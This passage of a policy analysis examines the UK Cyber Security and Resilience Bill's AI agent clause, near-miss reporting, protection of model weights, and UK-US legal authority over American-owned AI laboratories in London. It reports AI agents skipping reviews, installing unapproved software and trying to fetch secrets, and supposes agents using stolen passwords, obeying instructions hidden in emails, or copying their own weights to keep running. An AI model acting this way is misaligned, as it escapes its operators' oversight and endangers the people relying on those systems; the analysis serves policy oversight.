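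Smith says that a developer could also fall within the Bill if the electricity company used an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. This is a much weaker case for regulation. The developer may not know that the electricity company exists, and it can't see or stop the agent. It could still be asked how it trained and tested the model, but it would be hard to argue that a download alone means it supplied the company "directly".

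Small changes to the story could decide whether the clause applies at all.

| What the agent does | Loss of oversight or control? |
|---|---|
| Finds the password and switches off the substation | Yes, because it acts outside its permissions and nobody stops it |
| Has permission to operate the substation and follows a badly worded instruction | Probably not, if staff could see its plan and cancel it |
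| Obeys an instruction that a criminal has hidden in an email | Probably, because the company has lost control to the criminal |
| Tries the password, but the control system rejects it | Arguably, but there may be no "incident" because nothing happened |

The first three rows describe the same outcome for the customers who lost power. This is a good reason to keep the ordinary reporting duty separate, so that the company can't avoid reporting by arguing about what "control" means.

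### Deciding the details later

If a clause leaves its main definitions to regulations, Parliament votes on the power before knowing who will be subject to it. Parliament can later reject the regulations but normally can't amend them, so an MP who agrees with most of them has to accept the rest or vote against them all.

Peers were already uneasy about how much the Bill left to ministers. In UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing ministers' power to use regulations to change the consultation and scrutiny required for a code of practice, following a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines delegated powers. His amendment came before the AI agent clause and dealt with a different part of the Bill, but the same concern applies to the clause.

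The reply is that AI changes too fast to be defined in an Act. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five. If it doubled every five months, the tasks would become about five times as long in the year after the Bill's introduction. A definition written into the Bill in November 2025 might already have looked out of date when the Lords debated agents in October 2026.

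That is a good reason to leave the technical definition of an agent to regulations. But Parliament could still have stated in the Bill which companies ministers may regulate, since the difference between a power company and a frontier developer will not change in five months.

The Lords agreed the clause only a week after the government tabled it on 19 October. The Commons committee that had examined the Bill line by line in February never saw it. MPs did debate the Lords amendments four weeks after the report stage debate, which Smith had expected to be the only real chance for scrutiny in either House. But according to Miller, when Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. The Hugging Face attack was an obvious example, so his hesitation may mean that the government hadn't decided whether the clause would cover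 such an incident.

Developers and operators had no chance to comment in October, but the consultation on the regulations should give them one. The consultation would be much more useful if the government published draft definitions with it.

### Delayed access to new models

Smith also argues that regulation delays the release of AI models in Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Delay can matter for security, because defenders need good models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Smith gives the example of someone using OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used on 70% of websites.

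These figures are weaker evidence against the clause than they look. The British delays happened before Parliament had passed any law on AI agents, so something else caused them. Even if the EU's AI Act explained the whole difference between the EU and the UK, it would account for only four in every hundred releases. In the percentages, a two-week delay also counts the same as a model that never arrives.

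The clause should give developers less reason to delay than a licensing scheme would, because it deals with incidents and doesn't require approval before release. That could change if ministers used the regulations to require testing in advance. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August that he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if necessary, ITPro reported. Developers might reasonably consider that when deciding whether to launch in Britain.

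AISI's early access to American models is more fragile. *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) describes President Trump's request in September to withhold models from British testers. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again. The request came before the government tabled the clause, so the UK could lose access without passing any law, although a developer that disliked the new regulations would have another reason to stop cooperating.

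### Near misses

An agent that tries a stolen password and fails does no damage, but its owner can learn something important from the attempt. HelmGuard found its own agents changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and installing unapproved outside software. One agent tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. According to Miller, these actions were buried 50 to 100 steps into a task. He writes that the Bill would let a company choose whether to report a near miss like this.

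HelmGuard has a commercial interest in persuading companies to monitor their agents, and its experience may not be typical. But if its own agents do this, less careful companies probably have similar incidents they haven't noticed.

One of the machine learning amendments the government refused in February would have partly addressed this problem. Ben Spencer's text, recorded by TheyWorkForYou, covered new kinds of failure even if the company had prevented their effects. By October the government itself was promising to look at near misses.

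The best argument against a compulsory duty is that it would produce too many reports. A company with a thousand agents might see one skip a review every hour. If it had to report every case, the regulator would be swamped and the serious cases would be hard to find. The duty could instead apply only when an agent tries to use a password it wasn't given, leave the systems it is allowed to use, or turn off its own monitoring. Companies could keep records of other incidents and provide them if an inspector asked.

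### Whether the clause protects model weights

The clause doesn't apply if a foreign intelligence service bribes an administrator to copy a model's weights, because nobody loses control of an AI agent. It probably doesn't apply if the service uses its own AI agent to steal the weights either, because the service still controls that agent and the developer never did.

The clause fits much better if the developer's own agent takes the weights. Developers now use agents to write code and run experiments, and some may need access to the systems that store models. An agent might copy the weights to an unprotected server to make its experiment run faster, or send them outside the company to keep a copy of itself running. Either would be a loss of control in the ordinary sense. The summer's incidents make this less far-fetched than it seemed a year earlier, though neither company reported that its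 agents had copied any weights.

Even then, the regulations would have to cover the developer. If they imposed duties only on operators of essential services, a developer could lose its most valuable unreleased model through its own agent without having to report it under the clause.

The clause could indirectly help against weight theft. A developer that had to record its agents' actions would have better logs, and someone reading them might notice a human thief. Restricting what agents can download would also limit what a spy could do after taking over an agent's account. But these benefits depend on which servers the agents can use. A spy who copied the weights from a server that no agent could use would leave no trace in the agents' logs.

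The MPs' plan for a separate AI Bill would come closer, because its safeguards would apply while a developer was still building a model. According to Society for Computers & Law, the committee identified ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including poor controls on training, internal use and containment, but not theft of weights. Containment is meant to stop an AI system from escaping, but limiting every route out of a training cluster also makes it harder for a thief to take the model. Ministers could get some of the same benefit from the AI agent clause if the regulations covered developers and treated any unauthorised copying of weights by an agent as a reportable incident.

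## UK and US authority over American-owned laboratories in London

Any duty that Britain puts on a frontier developer will probably fall on a company that is also subject to US government orders. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as covering people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. British engineers in the London office therefore lost the right to use Anthropic's best models, and no British minister could restore it.

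Britain has most authority over an American-owned laboratory's people and buildings in London, and over who buys the company. The United States can control the parent company and its technology almost anywhere.

### Screening takeovers

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block deals that threaten national security or attach conditions to them. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that works in the UK in one of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. The buyer must notify the government again before passing 50% or reaching 75%. Any such deal completed without approval is void.

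The AI category covers only work on AI that identifies or tracks people, objects or events, and on AI for advanced robotics or cyber security. A general-purpose model that can find software vulnerabilities seems to qualify under cyber security. Ministers consulted on new definitions in 2025, so the current regulations need checking. Unlike the NIS Regulations, the Act applies whether or not a company has customers, so it can cover a laboratory that has never released a model.

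Google bought DeepMind in 2014, seven years before Parliament passed the Act. Ministers can review a completed deal only if it closed on or after 12 November 2020, so they can't reopen the purchase or impose security conditions on it. The transfer of DeepMind's daily management to California in August didn't give them grounds to intervene either, because Google already owned the company. OpenAI and Anthropic set up their own London companies, so there was no takeover to review.

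If Alphabet later sold a third of DeepMind Technologies to a foreign investment fund, the fund would probably have to notify the government. Ministers could approve the sale on condition that the fund's staff never had access to model weights and that an outside auditor checked this every year. An order setting these conditions could be as detailed as the telecoms code, but it could only address risks created by the sale, not poor security unrelated to the fund.

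The Act also covers purchases and licences of software and trade secrets, although the parties don't have to notify the government of these in advance. In July 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could presumably also stop a London laboratory from licensing its model weights. The Act doesn't cover theft, because it applies only when someone acquires a "right or interest" in the asset.

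### British export controls and secret notices

British export law requires a licence to send listed military and dual-use technology abroad. This includes emailing a file or letting someone in another country open it on a British server. Model weights don't appear to have their own entry on the list, although a model built specifically to break into computers might match an existing entry on hacking tools. Officials can also tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because it may help a weapons programme or the armed forces of a country under an arms embargo, which for this purpose includes China. The current list and embargo rules are on the government's export control pages.

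British export controls mostly depend on where the technology goes. If a manager at King's Cross shows a model's weights to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, that usually doesn't count as an export. The main exception concerns weapons of mass destruction. Export law deals with what a company sends abroad, so it doesn't set a standard for how well the company must guard what it keeps.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue two kinds of notice that could affect a laboratory. A technical capability notice requires a company to maintain the means to carry out warrants, such as a way to intercept a suspect's messages. A national security notice requires a company in the UK to take steps that a minister considers necessary for national security, which can include helping an intelligence service. A judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve either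 notice, and the company may not reveal that it has received one.

Both kinds of notice apply to "telecommunications operators", which the Act defines far more broadly than telecoms security law does, to include anyone who controls a communications system that is at least partly in the UK. A company that sells a model API probably qualifies. The company that runs a laboratory's office network arguably does too, even if it has no customers. A minister might therefore be able to make a London laboratory help MI5 monitor a suspected spy's computer. The notices exist to get a company's help with intelligence work and investigations, so they are poorly suited to anything more general. A capability notice that required a developer to keep open a way into customers' conversations could even make its systems less secure.

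### American demands for data

According to Hansard, Dame Chi Onwurah told MPs in June that American law, including the CLOUD Act of 2018, lets the US government compel American companies to hand over data they hold in the UK. She was broadly right, though investigators need a warrant, subpoena or court order. The CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce customer data they control, wherever the server is.

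If a British start-up keeps its unreleased model on an American cloud company's servers in Hertfordshire, an American judge could issue a warrant in a criminal case requiring the cloud company to produce the files. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers isn't a cloud customer, but American courts can also order a company to produce its own records held abroad. Neither power lets officials collect models simply because they want them.

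A UK-US data access agreement, in force since October 2022, lets investigators in each country send orders for electronic data directly to providers in the other. Before that, British police who wanted a suspect's emails from a Californian company had to ask the American government, which could take many months. The agreement covers crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, which includes stealing trade secrets for a foreign power but not the basic hacking offence, which has a two-year maximum. British orders can't target American citizens or anyone in the United States, and American orders under the agreement can't target people in Britain.

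### American export controls on weights and foreign staff

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. If an American company's London office shows the technology to someone from a third country, that is a "deemed reexport". An American developer whose weights were under export control would have to check its London researchers' nationalities before letting them open the files.

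In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. An exception would have let companies based in Britain and other close allies receive weights without applying for a licence. These details are best confirmed in the text of the rule.

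Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025 but never had to, because two days earlier BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule remained formally in place for another eighteen months. A new rule on chips, effective from 19 November 2026, then removed the control on weights and a related control on certain products made abroad with American technology (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Since then, no American export control has named model weights.

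BIS can still tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June. In the letter, which Reuters (2026) saw, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, justified the requirement by saying that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. But the trigger, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), was a reported way to get around the models' safeguards, and nobody had stolen any weights.

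The letter went further than earlier American practice by treating the model itself as controlled technology and its use through an API as an export. BIS had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 suggesting that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS the power to control such access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside.

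On 26 June Lutnick let "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He later withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). This left it unclear whether he had the power to impose them. The head of BIS told Congress in July that no other department had reviewed the order and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026). One American department could therefore cut off London staff's access again at a few hours' notice.

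The November rule also affects some British companies. It restricts the supply of advanced chips to any data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is very roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A British data centre already above this threshold has 90 days to get an American licence or risk losing future supplies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, because the rule regulates a service that companies outside the United States provide.

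### A theft discovered in London

Suppose a researcher in an American developer's London office secretly copies the weights of two models. The first runs on servers in Hertfordshire, Ireland and Virginia and is available to customers. The second is unreleased and is stored on a training cluster in Iowa. A security engineer in London discovers the copying on a Tuesday morning, and the evidence points to a foreign intelligence service. The researcher works for the developer's British subsidiary, which is also the parent company's UK representative under the NIS Regulations. The parent, in California, runs the servers and sells the API.

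| Who might be told | Must the company tell them? |
|---|---|
| Information Commissioner | Arguably, within 72 hours, about the released model |
| MI5, the police and the NCSC | No |
| The European Union's AI Office | Probably, if the developer sells the released model in the EU |
| California's emergency services office | Only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| The FBI | No general duty |
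| American investors | Yes, if the parent has listed shares and the theft is material |

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI models treats the theft of weights as a serious incident, with a first report due within five days. California's 2025 law, SB 53, has weaker reporting rules but does more to prevent theft. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights. This is closer to a standing duty to protect the Iowa model than anything in British law. Both texts need checking, particularly SB 53, because the federal government has been trying to override state AI laws.

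The developer would be wise to call MI5 and the police on Tuesday whether or not it has to. British police can arrest the researcher under the National Security Act 2023 and search her desk and her flat. The FBI cannot arrest her or carry out those searches in London, but it can investigate the parent's systems in Virginia and Iowa. US prosecutors might bring charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which they used in 2024 against a former Google engineer accused of taking AI trade secrets. Irish police would have to handle any search of the servers in Ireland.

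The best evidence is probably the access logs, which the parent company holds in California and can simply give to British detectives. If detectives also want the researcher's private emails from an American provider, they can use the data access agreement, unless she is an American citizen. In that case, they have to use the slower government channel.

Staff at an American-owned laboratory in London must obey British criminal law and any order from a British court. In practice they will also follow instructions from the parent company in California, because it controls their accounts. An American export order could bind them personally, since the US Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over controlled technology wherever it is. British ministers have much less power. Until the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is in force, a minister could only ask the parent to freeze every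 London account, unless the Investigatory Powers Act applied. Afterwards a minister could direct the parent if its API made it a regulated company, and the Bill's newest powers might extend to developers abroad.

### Where the duties conflict

The company can usually report a theft without revealing that the government has given it a secret order. But if MI5 wants the researcher to believe that nobody has noticed, a listed parent's duty to tell American investors about the theft could still get in the way. Only the US Attorney General can approve a delay, so a British minister would have to persuade the US government to allow one.

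If a minister serves a national security notice on the London subsidiary, its staff need permission to tell the parent company about it, even though only the parent's engineers can change the servers. The proposed vendor directions raise the same difficulty, since ministers could forbid a company to discuss them, according to The Record. If either order were drafted carelessly, it could leave the London managers legally responsible for something they had no technical means to do.

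A second American letter like the one in June would cause a worse conflict if a British minister had ordered the developer to search its systems for hidden copies of the model. Most of the London engineers who could do the search would count as foreign nationals under American rules, and they would break those rules by opening the files. The Bill's power to lift conflicting requirements covers only those in British law.

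The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, so a London employer that withdraws access from its British and Indian staff but not its American staff may also be discriminating unlawfully. British legislation can authorise such treatment in some circumstances, but an American order probably can't. Anthropic avoided the problem in June by turning the two models off for everybody. According to Mayer Brown, the company said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice.

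British and American investigators can also conflict when they want the same result. The FBI might want the researcher's account closed to protect the Iowa cluster, while British police want it left open until they know who is receiving the files. No statute in either country decides between them, so the choice falls to the American parent company, which controls the account.

### Cooperation and its limits

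AI agreements between Britain and the United States mostly concern testing. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum under which their AI institutes would test models together and exchange staff. A broader technology deal followed in September 2025, but the United States suspended it that December in a trade dispute. Its current status should be confirmed with both governments. Neither document is binding or appears to settle who protects the weights of a developer that works in both countries, though secret arrangements between MI5 and the FBI may well do so.

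No official American response to the AI agent clause had appeared by 4 December 2026. Smith objects to the clause partly because Britain depends on American and Chinese models, which gives ministers a reason to avoid annoying Washington. In 2025 the Home Office reportedly used a technical capability notice to demand access to Apple customers' encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers. American officials pressed Britain to drop the demand, and the US director of national intelligence said it had agreed to do so. Later reports described a second, narrower notice.

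Enforcement could cause more friction. The ICO is investigating X and its sister company xAI over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, and Ofcom is separately investigating X. The International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* suggests that a large fine could provoke a political reaction from the American administration. The US government should find an order to protect model weights easier to accept, because it would protect an American company's property from states that the US also fears.

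### The digital sovereignty clause

MPs debated dependence on foreign technology four days after the June letter. New clause 13 would have required ministers to publish a digital sovereignty strategy within a year, covering the risks of foreign interference and of relying on foreign suppliers. MPs rejected it on 16 June by 255 votes to 77.

Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat MP who proposed the clause, argued that government departments had moved much of their work to two American cloud companies, which must obey American law. The Open Rights Group had made a similar case in January, comparing reliance on a few American firms to buying all the country's energy from one foreign supplier (Horton, 2026, *Open Rights Group urges UK to curb US tech reliance*). Onwurah added that the government doesn't record how much it depends on Amazon and Microsoft, so it can't say how bad the problem is.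 Another MP asked Collins what a strategy could do about Taiwanese chips. She didn't answer directly, but said this was why Britain needed to set priorities.

Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, spent days trying to get British users exempted from the Anthropic order, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the episode showed why Britain needed "sovereign AI capability". But Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had said in April that sovereignty meant reducing excessive dependence rather than going it alone, PoliticsHome reports.

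New clause 13 concerned the technology that regulated organisations use, and would have committed ministers to favour products "developed in the UK by UK organisations". It would not have required any laboratory to protect its weights. The clause didn't define a UK organisation, so it is unclear whether DeepMind, an American-owned laboratory at King's Cross, would count. If it did, a hospital could meet the aim by buying Gemini and remain just as exposed to a letter from the US government. If it didn't, the policy would exclude the most successful AI laboratory in the country. Even a British-owned developer would probably train its models on chips subject to American export controls.

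### Would British duties duplicate American ones?

One view is that Britain should leave the protection of model weights to the United States, where the parent companies, most of the servers and the senior security staff are. A developer can't sensibly run different access controls in London and California, and each extra regulator would hold another list of the developer's weaknesses. In June, a single American letter changed a developer's behaviour within hours, and no British regulator could expect to match that.

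There is less American protection to duplicate than this view assumes. The only export control that named weights is no longer in force, and it covered who could receive them, not how well a developer had to guard them. The June letter was about what the models could do. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own security plans but largely lets them decide what those plans contain, and California can't check who enters a building in London.

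The opposing view, that Britain can't leave work on its own soil to another state, is convincing for people and premises. The FBI can't run an informant inside a London laboratory without British agreement, and MI5 is far more likely to know that a foreign service has approached someone who works there. American officials may also have different priorities after a theft, and would naturally warn American hospitals first. But the argument gives Britain little reason to write its own engineering rules for a cluster in Iowa, which British inspectors can't visit and which the developer can disconnect from London.

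Britain could sensibly accept an American audit of the servers abroad, provided the developer shared the results, and check the London staff, accounts and offices itself. However, no US federal law appears to require such an audit.
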